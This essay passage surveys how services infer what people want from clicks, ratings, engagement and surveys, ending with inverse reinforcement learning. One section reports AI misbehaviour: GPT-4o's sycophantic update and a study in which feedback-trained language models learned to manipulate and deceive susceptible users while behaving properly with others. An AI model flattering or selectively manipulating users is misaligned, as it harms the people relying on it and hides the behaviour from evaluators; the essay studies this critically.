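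Researchers often miss such failures because they test a model on clicks from the same ranking system that supplied the training data. Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift*, point out that the test clicks then have the same biases as the training clicks. A model can predict those clicks well and still fail once the order changes, as the wrong explanation does when it predicts a click rate of 0.12 for film B at the top instead of 0.48. Deffayet and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse when a program uses the model to search for the best ranking, because the search favours rankings that the model wrongly scores highly.

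### Behaviour that weighting can't correct

Joachims and colleagues' eye-tracking results already show that the position-based model is too simple, since the students looked at two results equally often and still preferred the first. Oosterhuis considers a more general method, which replaces each click with a number *f*₁ and each non-click with a number *f*₀, and averages them. Both numbers may depend on how the service displayed the item, but not on the item's relevance. If the click probability is *p*, the average comes to

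*f*₀ + *p*(*f*₁ − *f*₀).

For an item that always appears in the same way, the average corrected click can equal the relevance *r* only if the click probability *p* is a straight-line function of relevance, *p* = α*r* + β, where α and β depend on the display.

Many kinds of behaviour fit a model in which the click rate is α times relevance, plus β. For the accidental clicks discussed earlier, β is the rate of accidental clicks and α is 1 − β. The model also covers trust in the search engine. If that trust leads people to click on 20% of irrelevant results at the top, and they click on 90% of relevant ones there, then β is 0.2 and α is 0.7. A top result with a relevance of 0.3 has a click rate of 0.41, and subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.3 again.

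No way of weighting individual clicks is unbiased for viewers who compare all the films on a list and pick one with a probability equal to its share of the list's total relevance. If the relevances of the other films add up to 0.6, a film with a relevance of 0.3 has a click probability of 0.3/0.9, or one third. Doubling its relevance to 0.6 raises this only to one half.

This is more a limit on the method than on what can be learned from clicks. Anyone who knew that viewers chose this way could use click rates instead of individual clicks. The ratio of clicks to non-clicks is 1 to 2 for the less relevant film and 1 to 1 for the other. Dividing the second ratio by the first shows that the second film is twice as relevant. Oosterhuis found no comparable limit on models fitted to the whole log, but he also found no general guarantee that they reach the right answer. He suggests that the field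 call its methods "debiased" or "click-based" instead of "unbiased".

Oosterhuis also found that the assumptions of pairwise debiasing rule out the bias it is meant to correct. The method assumes that at each position the click probability is a fixed multiple of relevance, *t*⁺*r*, and the probability of no click is a fixed multiple of irrelevance, *t*⁻(1 − *r*). The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every item, so once two items with different relevances have appeared in the same position, both multiples must be 1. The click probability then equals relevance, which leaves no bias to correct. Oosterhuis notes that the method's inventors nevertheless reported promising improvements on a real service.

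### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulated users. The Chinese search company Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts also graded, from 0 to 4, how well 397,572 documents matched particular queries. In the first tests, run by the researchers who published the data, none of four standard corrections did clearly better than ignoring position bias.

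Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the tests were at fault. A random ordering of the graded documents scored higher than any of the original models. More than 20% of the documents in the logs were placeholders without useful text, and one correction had used propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's user data. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data and trained six methods with corrections and three without on about 1.8 million sessions, using several sets of input features.

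Four ways of estimating position bias, which relied on different information, all showed that people's attention dropped steeply after the first few results. The corrections that predict click probabilities predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model did. But this didn't consistently improve the rankings when Hager and colleagues compared them with the experts' grades. The choice of input features and training objective made a much larger difference.

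They then trained six language models from scratch with the default settings. The score in the table adds up the grades of the top ten results, giving less weight to those further down. A random ordering scores about 6.69.

| What the model learns to predict | Correction for position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on each result separately | None | 7.251 |
| Clicks on each result separately | Two-tower | 7.456 |
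| Clicks on each result separately | Inverse-propensity weighting | 6.296 |
| Clicks across the whole list | None | 8.478 |
| Clicks across the whole list | Inverse-propensity weighting | 7.450 |
| Clicks across the whole list | Joint estimate of propensity and relevance | 7.802 |

Of the models that Hager and colleagues trained on clicks, the best had no correction, and inverse-propensity weighting made one perform worse than chance. BM25, an older formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, did better than all of them.

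Several explanations are possible. The models learned from the ten results that searchers saw, but the experts also graded documents from the top thousand candidates, most of them presumably much worse. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Users' behaviour may also be more complicated than the position-based model allows. Hager and colleagues think the clicks probably did determine the propensities, since the four estimates agreed. But they suspect that items changed position because of the circumstances of a search and not at random. If Baidu moved a page about a football match to the top on the day of the match, when more people wanted it, a comparison of its click rates at different positions would count the extra interest as an effect of position.

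Searchers and experts may want different things. An expert grades how well a document matches a query, while a searcher may already have read the obvious page and be looking for another. The corrections could therefore recover what searchers find attractive and still score badly on the experts' grades. These results can't show whether this is happening, because the logs contain few clicks on the queries that experts graded. They also cover only one search engine and only corrections for position. *CLAX* (2025) has since presented software that can train click models on the entire dataset instead of a sample.

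The correction is mathematically sound, but its benefit on a large real service is uncertain. Knowing that people look less at lower results doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

### Ratings that people choose to give

Ratings have a similar problem, because people mostly rate what they chose to watch. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 would give a horror film five stars and the other 80 would give it two, for an average of 2.6. Half of the fans watch and rate it, but only one in twenty of the others do. The service receives ten ratings of five stars and four of two stars, which average 4.1.

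In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) compared ratings of songs that users of a Yahoo music service had chosen to rate with ratings of songs picked at random. Low ratings were much more common among the random songs.

Inverse-propensity weighting works here too. Each fan's rating counts twice, because half the fans left one, and each of the other ratings counts 20 times. The weighted average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 2)/100, which is 2.6 again. But the service has to know these propensities. In this example they depend on what people think of the film, and the service doesn't know that for the 86 who left no rating. Those 86 might all love the film but dislike filling in forms. The service could estimate the propensities from people's ages and viewing histories, which would work if people with the same age and history were equally likely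 to leave a rating whatever they thought of the film. Otherwise it has to ask a random sample, as the Yahoo study did.

The service may not need the correction. The corrected average of 2.6 describes how everybody would rate the film, including people who would never choose it. If the service wants to tell a horror fan how much other fans enjoyed the film, the ten five-star ratings are the better guide. Selective rating is a bias only if the service uses the average for a group that differs from the people who rated.

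### The same film rated twice

Ratings also vary when nothing about the film has changed. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) asked people to rate the same films on three occasions and found that their ratings often changed. People were more consistent about films they loved or hated than about those they rated in the middle of the scale.

Asking people to rate the same film twice lets researchers estimate the limit on how accurately any system can predict ratings. Suppose a person's two ratings are *t* + ε₁ and *t* + ε₂, where *t* is her settled opinion and the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The difference between her ratings has variance 2σ², so researchers can estimate σ without observing *t*. Even a system that knew *t* exactly would predict her next rating with a root-mean-square error of σ.

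Suppose people rate 100 films twice, giving the same rating to 70 and changing it by one star for the other 30. The mean squared difference is 0.30. This is twice the variance of the error in a single rating, so σ² is 0.15 and σ is about 0.39 stars. A system with an error of 0.40 has almost nothing left to learn from such ratings, and if a system's measured error on new ratings is 0.30, the test is probably flawed. This estimate of σ assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. It will be too low if people remember their first rating and repeat it, and too high if their tastes have changed.

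This noise is less harmful than selective rating because it mostly cancels over many ratings, whereas the horror film's extra star and a half would not cancel.

### What a corrected click measures

A service can avoid position bias by assigning what people see at random. Upworthy did this between 2013 and 2015, when it showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks on each. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these tests to measure how well a language model could predict clicks. When they simply asked the model to choose between two headlines, it picked the one with more clicks in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, little better than guessing. After they trained it on click data from earlier tests, it was right in 86.5%.

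These were the easiest pairs, because Jung and An took the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test. When the trained model had to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it was right 46.1% of the time. Still, it had learned something about readers that position did not explain.

In one test, two headlines for the same article about Batman's mental health had click rates of 1.20% and 0.27%. Random assignment rules out a better position or more receptive readers as the explanation. Since the article was the same, the difference of more than four to one reflects the appeal of the headlines rather than the quality of the article.

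Park notes that in the news app's logs, too, a click recorded that somebody had opened an article but not how long they spent on it or whether they finished it. A reader may even dislike the kind of headline she clicks on.

At best, a corrected click rate measures how likely people are to choose an item once they have noticed it. The raw click rate can be a very poor measure of this, as it was for films A and B. The correction is possible because the service controls exposure and can vary it to see how clicks change. Rearranging the list will not show whether people were glad they clicked, because that depends on what happened afterwards.

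## Where behaviour and approval part from what people want

Click rates that have been corrected for position show what people choose from a list they have read. Many economists would say that these choices show what people want, because preferring one thing to another just means choosing it.

Economists call this idea revealed preference, and it goes back to Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. He needed only that shoppers be consistent. Suppose a shopper buys bundle *x* at prices *p* when she could have afforded bundle *y*, so that *p*·*x* ≥ *p*·*y*. If she later buys *y* at prices *p*′, then *x* must by then be out of her reach:

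*p*′·*x* > *p*′·*y*.

An economist can say that a shopper who keeps to this rule prefers *x* to *y*, without asking how she feels about either.

Gul and Pesendorfer defend this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economists use utility to summarise and predict choices, so evidence about feelings or brain activity cannot refute a theory that isn't about them. They also don't think economists are responsible for making people happier. A film service could take the same position if it only wanted to forecast plays, but not if it says it aims at satisfaction, because it is then making a claim about how people feel.

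Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he points out that people often act from commitment. Someone who sits through a friend's documentary out of loyalty has chosen it over a comedy she would have enjoyed more. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) he describes a guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but declines when only one is left. The guest is being polite, since taking the last apple is a different action from taking one of two. An observer needs to know something about manners to interpret these choices, which otherwise look inconsistent because the guest prefers an apple to nothing only when there are two.

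Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier paper, *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), gives a partial answer by looking at choices between menus. A dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers. If she cared only about the best dish available, a longer menu could never be worse, so her choice reveals that the burger would tempt her. Behaviour can thus reveal a conflict within a person, but the record has to include her choice of restaurant, not just what she ate there.

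### The smart pantry

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's tastes from what she eats and orders her food accordingly. It never forgets the milk, and it sends her samples of things she turns out to like. But she can't resist Doritos, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags always get eaten, so it orders large ones, and then more of them, until she is eating far more than she wants to. The manufacturer sells pantries and would like her to recommend one to her friends, so it has no reason to overfeed her. It mistakenly assumed that she wants whatever she eats.

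Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the pantry has to work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it. They compare it to sonar, where an echo that returns after *t* seconds gives a distance of *vt*/2. Here *v* is the speed of sound in water, which varies with temperature, pressure and salinity. If an echo takes two seconds and *v* is 1,500 metres a second, the object is 1,500 metres away. If *v* is actually 1,450, the object is 50 metres closer. More echoes would measure the time more precisely but wouldn't correct the speed. The pantry needs a similar figure for how much a bag within reach makes its owner eat, but that figure can't be obtained from physics.

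Her old habit of buying small bags was a clue to what she wanted, like the dieter's choice of restaurant. Once the pantry took over the shopping, she no longer chose the bag size, and her eating was the only behaviour left to learn from.

Tiredness, like temptation, can make people's behaviour differ from what they want. Developers of models that read X-rays usually train them on radiologists' reports, and studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no diagnostic algorithm that accounts for tiredness. A model that predicted every report perfectly would also predict the errors radiologists make when tired, but a hospital wants to know what they would conclude when rested.

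Kleinberg and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They concede that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences", a phrase whose meaning is uncertain.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the pantry mistake mathematically. In their model, a platform wants only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Each user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2" share control of her behaviour, but the model counts only system 2's benefits as hers.

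Three numbers describe the content. The first, *v*, is the average value of an item to her while she still wants to be there. The second, *q*, called the span, is the probability after each item that she wants to continue. The third, *p*, is the probability that an item makes system 1 carry on regardless of what system 2 wants. The paper calls *p* "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating. A fourth number, *W*, is what she would gain from spending the same time on something else.

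She wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each brings her a net benefit of *v* − *W*. System 1 then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs her *W*. Her average net benefit *S* and session length *T* are therefore

E[*S*] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
E[*T*] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the first quantity would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all.

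In this example, *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so she wants five items, and the platform steadily makes its content harder to stop consuming.

| Moreishness *p* | Average session length | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session lengths would see steady improvement until its keenest user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Here that level is *p* = 10/11, at which she watches 15 items.

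Moreishness isn't always bad for her, because content that grips people may also be better. Suppose *v* = 3 + *p*. Her benefit then peaks at about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, compared with 10 from content with no pull. Maximising engagement still overshoots this peak, pushing *p* to about 0.94, where she watches some 20 items and gains nothing.

The model also has an identification problem like the one with accidental clicks. Suppose a feed of cookery lessons has a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5, and a feed of celebrity gossip has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.75, with *v* and *W* as before. Sessions average five items on both feeds. Because session length depends on *p* and *q* in exactly the same way, swapping them leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the platform cannot tell which feed is which, however many sessions it records. Yet the cookery feed brings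 its viewer an average benefit of 7, and the gossip feed a benefit of 1.

Engagement and benefit can disagree for only two reasons in this model. The most engaging content may be more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it may have a longer span and a lower value. The second can happen without any weakness of will, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches what one short video could have taught. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement works well. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the content that is best for the viewer holds her for ten items. The paper's bound then limits her loss to about 2.3, out of a possible benefit of about 20.

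These results depend on treating system 2 as the real person, which is an assumption about whose wishes count. Given that assumption, the model shows how a well-meaning platform could go wrong, but not how often real platforms do.

### Audits of Facebook, Twitter and a news app

Some of the evidence comes from *Automating Automaticity* (2023), by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, which shares two authors with *The Inversion Problem*. It audited and compared two Facebook algorithms. Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, and People You May Know ranks possible new friends by how likely the user is to connect with them. People tend to scroll through posts quickly but think more about whom they befriend.

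According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the auditors found that Feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users in the United States, and did the reverse for Black users. In India it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The difference remained after the auditors allowed for users' interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from both groups about equally. People You May Know did not show the same pattern.

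The auditors' explanation is that people favour their own group more when they act automatically, and that Feed learned this from their scrolling. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two algorithms also choose from different candidates and predict different things. A laboratory experiment gives the explanation some support, because users of a simplified recommender seemed to make more biased choices under time pressure.

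Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined Twitter more directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

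Users rated the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political ones. The political tweets it chose were also angrier and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement-based ranking than with chronological ranking. The algorithm therefore seems a clear improvement when judged by time spent, but users' ratings suggest that it barely helps overall and makes political content worse.

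Overall, though, participants did not rate the algorithm's selection worse than the chronological list. The study is better evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people want for a particular kind of content than that it is a poor measure for all content. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row.

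Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's tweets by their stated preferences, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people had removed a bias towards their own race or religion on Facebook, but here it may have strengthened a bias towards their own party. Some partisanship seems deliberate. However, the pool of tweets was small and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents for people to approve of.

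Park's study of a news app compares clicks with the interests readers had selected in their profiles. For 77% of the 698 readers, the category they clicked most often was one of their selected interests. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because popular categories match many people's profiles. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among readers, the match rate was still 62%.

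Park also measured the overlap between a reader's selected categories *P* and the set *C* of up to three categories they clicked most:

*J* = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P* ∪ *C*|.

Suppose a reader selects politics, science and sport, and clicks mostly on sport, crime and celebrities. One of the five categories appears in both sets, so *J* is 0.2, the median in the study. The mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

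Readers may have wanted more than a quarter of what they clicked, since the score can be low for other reasons. A reader who selects six interests can't score above 0.5, even if all her clicks match them. Sparse data also lowers the score. The third of readers whose clicks differed most from their profiles had typically clicked only twice, and among readers with at least ten clicks the mean rose to 0.31. The app kept only the latest version of each profile, so some readers may have changed their interests after clicking.

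A mismatch between what people say they want and what they choose does not show which record is wrong. A reader may tick "science" because she wants to follow science, or because she would like to be the kind of person who does. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, describe this as a conflict between "shoulds" and "wants", and say that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The study they cite for this followed DVD rental customers, who kept highbrow films longer before returning them. A customer who neglects a documentary may have given in to temptation, or may have overestimated how much she liked documentaries.

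Behaviour after a break can help separate habit from preference. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used the site 22% less than before and reported greater well-being. The payments had ended by then, so the drop is evidence that some of their earlier use was habit. Their continued use suggests that they still wanted much of the rest.

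### Approval of an assistant's answers

A person who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel rates the advice before finding out how the quarrel ends, and she may like an answer because it takes her side. Her thumbs-up can therefore mislead, even though it seems more trustworthy than a click because she has read the answer and is deliberately judging it.

OpenAI encountered this problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that developers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

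A second post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, though it doesn't attribute the whole failure to the ratings.

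A small example shows how a helpful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training maximises

main reward + λ × predicted approval,

the frank answer wins as long as λ is below 0.5, and the flattering one wins above that. The main reward still favours frankness by as much as it did before, but the total no longer does.

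The tests before the release mostly had the same flaw. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but that test couldn't show whether they liked it for a bad reason. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

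Experiments suggest that people often approve of answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would get more sycophantic answers. However, the experiments measured people's intentions soon after the conversation, and some participants may well have been right about their quarrels.

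Training on such feedback can also produce harm that is hard to find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models came to manipulate users whenever this earned better ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models still identified and manipulated them while behaving properly with everyone else. A random sample of fifty conversations would include, on average, one with a susceptible user. Real people may be harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones.

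Public votes on answers also favour some qualities over others. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, comparing each answer's votes only with those of other answers to the same question. Answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative relationship with votes. When the researchers asked language models for more engaging answers, the models added evidence and step-by-step justification instead. Zhang and colleagues treat this mismatch as a gap to close, but it is also a reason for a developer who wants accurate answers not to train on votes. The hearts that users gave to Meta AI's goodbyes were a milder case of the same problem.

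### Small surveys and large logs

The cheapest remedy is to ask a small number of people and use their answers to interpret everyone else's behaviour. Suppose a service has a log of a million evening sessions, of which 700,000 were short and 300,000 long. It asks 400 people after each kind of session whether they are glad they spent the time that way. If 80% say yes after short sessions and 40% after long ones, the estimated share of all sessions that people are glad of is

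0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68,

with a margin of error of about 0.03. Eight hundred replies have given a meaning to a million log entries. If a redesign then turns 100,000 short sessions into long ones, viewing time rises but the estimate falls to 0.64.

This works if people who reply resemble those who don't, and if a long session means the same thing after the redesign as before. The 100,000 people who now stay longer might be enjoying themselves more than people who stayed that long before, so the service would need to survey some of them too. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest grouping people and products by observable characteristics, so that a service needn't ask everyone about everything. A sample might show that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. The pantry service could then treat similar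 customers accordingly.

A platform can also use a survey to distinguish the cookery feed from the gossip feed, which no amount of data on session lengths could do. Under the model's assumptions, a viewer who has watched ten cookery items is about 14.5 better off on average, while one who has watched ten gossip items is about 1.5 worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when span exceeds moreishness, sessions beyond a certain length become more beneficial the longer they last, and that the opposite holds when moreishness exceeds span. To find out which kind of feed it has, a platform therefore only has to ask people how they feel after sessions of different lengths.

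The app could also ask users how long they had meant to stay. If they want five items and watch nine, the four extra items equal *p*/(1 − *p*), so the moreishness, *p*, is 0.8. However, reducing unwanted use shouldn't become the goal, because somebody who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

Another remedy is to compare signals that take different amounts of thought. People may click on an article almost automatically, but finishing it or commenting usually takes more deliberation. Kleinberg and colleagues propose looking for content where these signals diverge, because clicks are most likely to mislead there. Park's data contain a hint of this. When readers reached articles through a category tab, their most-clicked category had an average weight of 0.195 in their profiles, compared with 0.122 when they clicked on headlines. Opening a tab takes a little more intention than tapping a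 headline, although readers who use tabs may differ in other ways.

Effort is only a rough guide to considered judgement. Someone can spend ten minutes writing a furious reply and later regret sending it.

Even the most deliberate signal in the log will contain some automatic behaviour, so a designer who wants to remove what remains has to extrapolate. Suppose a bias towards one's own group measures 0.30 for actions with an automaticity score of 0.9, and 0.15 for actions with a score of 0.5. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a score of 0.1, but a curve on which the bias halves with every drop of 0.4 still gives 0.075 there. Both fit the data perfectly, so choosing between them requires a quantitative psychological theory. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that psychology has few such theories. They still think partial knowledge is useful, since a pantry that merely treated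 Doritos as ambiguous and kept restocking the vegetables would be an improvement.

### Help with deciding

Instead of guessing what people would want after careful thought, a system could help them think. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write *D*\*(*X*) for the choice somebody in circumstances *X* would make after carefully considering the information available to her, and *D*(*X*) for the choice she makes. Her error is

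ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*).

Revealed preference assumes that the error, ε, is zero. A policy that nudges everyone towards saving more assumes that ε has the same sign for everyone, or at least most people. A typical recommender assumes that errors average out among similar people. Ludwig and colleagues argue that errors can differ from person to person in size and direction, so neither copying people's choices nor pushing them all the same way will work. For example, someone about to be evicted may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues call their goal "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls.

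One of their examples shows how an institution can mistake confusion for a decision. In New York City, 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence failed to appear in court. The penalties were based on the assumption that they had chosen not to come. When researchers redesigned the form so that the date and place were easy to find, failures fell by 7 percentage points, so the clearer form prevented about one absence in seven. With the old form, the court had recorded people who would have come if the form had been clearer in the same way as people who defied it.

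Ludwig and colleagues' model for better help is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that offered employees a conversation with a financial consultant. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the conversation. Among those who met the consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% chose no increase. A single default savings rate would have treated them all alike. Ludwig and colleagues think algorithms could offer similar conversations cheaply, by explaining confusing terms, predicting risks and pointing out common errors of reasoning.

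Ludwig and colleagues propose checking whether such help works by giving a small random sample of users new information or a different framing and seeing whether they change their minds. If they don't, their decision may be close to what they would choose on reflection. The researchers call this test imperfect. Sycophancy could undermine it, because the participants whom a chatbot had flattered became more certain that they were right and so might well have passed. A stubborn person would pass too. The test is better at finding decisions that people haven't thought through than at confirming that they have thought one through. An assistant trained on its users' approval would also be a poor choice for the consultant's job.

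### Survey answers are traces too

A sceptic could say that these remedies only replace one record with another, since survey answers are records too, like clicks. Morewedge and colleagues warn against completely replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often know which option they like without knowing how they came to like it.

The sceptic is right that surveys have no privileged access to what people want. They can still help, provided that their errors differ from the errors in clicks. Suppose one person in ten gives the wrong answer, whichever way they feel. If *g* is the share who are really glad, the share who say so is

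0.9*g* + 0.1(1 − *g*) = 0.1 + 0.8*g*.

The 80% and 40% reported in the earlier example would then correspond to true figures of 87.5% and 37.5%. The survey slightly understates the difference between short and long sessions, but still shows correctly which kind people value more.

Errors that depend on the content do more damage. If viewers of a reality show are embarrassed to admit they enjoyed it, and viewers of a documentary are embarrassed to admit they were bored, a survey can rank the two programmes wrongly, and surveying more people won't correct the error. A service could look for behaviour that is hard to fake, such as whether people return after a month away or pay to keep the programme. Surveys, clicks and returns may all be wrong in the same direction, but a conclusion supported by all three is harder to dismiss than one based on clicks alone.

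### Whose judgement counts

The other common objection is that it is paternalistic to override what people do in favour of what they supposedly want. Whether it is depends on who decided what they want. The pantry's owner had set her own limit by buying small bags, so a pantry that kept to this limit would be following her instructions, and the pantry that sent large bags overrode them. The charge of paternalism would be fair if she had never set a limit and the manufacturer decided that people of her age should eat fewer crisps.

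A service that shortens everyone's sessions because a survey found that most people regret long ones will frustrate the minority who enjoy them. Ludwig and colleagues make this criticism of nudges. Letting users set their own limits respects the differences between them, but some may not get round to doing it.

A service that has to put something at the top of the page can't avoid influencing what people see. Ranking by clicks favours whatever appeals to the impulses behind those clicks, and a chronological list favours accounts that post often. Milli and colleagues tested a way to use this discretion without overriding anyone's stated wishes. They ranked tweets by users' own answers, as before, but broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile towards political opponents, rather than at random. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers. The new ranking greatly reduced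 hostile content without showing people more from their own side than Twitter's algorithm or the chronological list did. If a user said she wanted a tweet, it still ranked above those she was indifferent to, however hostile it was.

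## Whether goals can be inferred from observed behaviour

Surveys, clicks and return visits are partial records, but even a complete record would not settle what people want. Suppose a service had a record of what a viewer would do in every situation she could be in, including those that never arise. It could predict each of her choices without error, and further observation would add nothing, yet it could still infer the wrong goals.

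Researchers study this inference under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every step, and looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is

*G* = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …,

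where *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this backwards, from a policy or a sample of somebody's actions to a reward function.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) pointed out that many reward functions usually fit the observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives a trivial example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most favours the observed policy over its alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but selecting a reward function this way is not evidence that the person has that goal.

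Many later methods assume that people are only roughly rational. They set the probability of doing *a* in state *s* proportional to

exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the total reward a person can expect if she does *a* and then acts well, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what unlimited data of various kinds would leave undetermined about a reward function. Even if a person is Boltzmann-rational and the service knows β, her policy leaves two ambiguities about her reward function.

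One concerns where the reward falls along the way. Take a viewer who opens a film's page from the home screen and then watches the film, with γ = 0.9. Perhaps watching is worth 10 to her and opening the page is worth nothing. From the home screen, the plan is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or perhaps opening the page is worth 9, watching is worth nothing, and she loses 10 if she goes back without watching. The plan is worth 9 again. Once she is on the page, going back is worse than watching by 1.9 on both accounts, so even her slips are equally likely. In general, adding

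γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ leaves her behaviour unchanged, for any function Φ that is zero where the sequence ends. In this example, Φ is 10 on the film's page and zero elsewhere.

The two accounts describe her very differently, but they rank all policies in the same order. A service meant only to help her with its existing screens can use either.

The other ambiguity concerns chance, and it can cause worse errors. Suppose a "Surprise me" button plays a comedy or a documentary with equal probability, and the viewer's behaviour shows that pressing it is worth 5 to her. The comedy could be worth 10 and the documentary nothing, or the reverse, because only the average affects what she does. If the service changes the button to play a comedy nine times in ten, pressing it will be worth 9 to her if she likes comedies and 1 if she likes documentaries. Skalse and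 colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any value for actions whose odds have changed.

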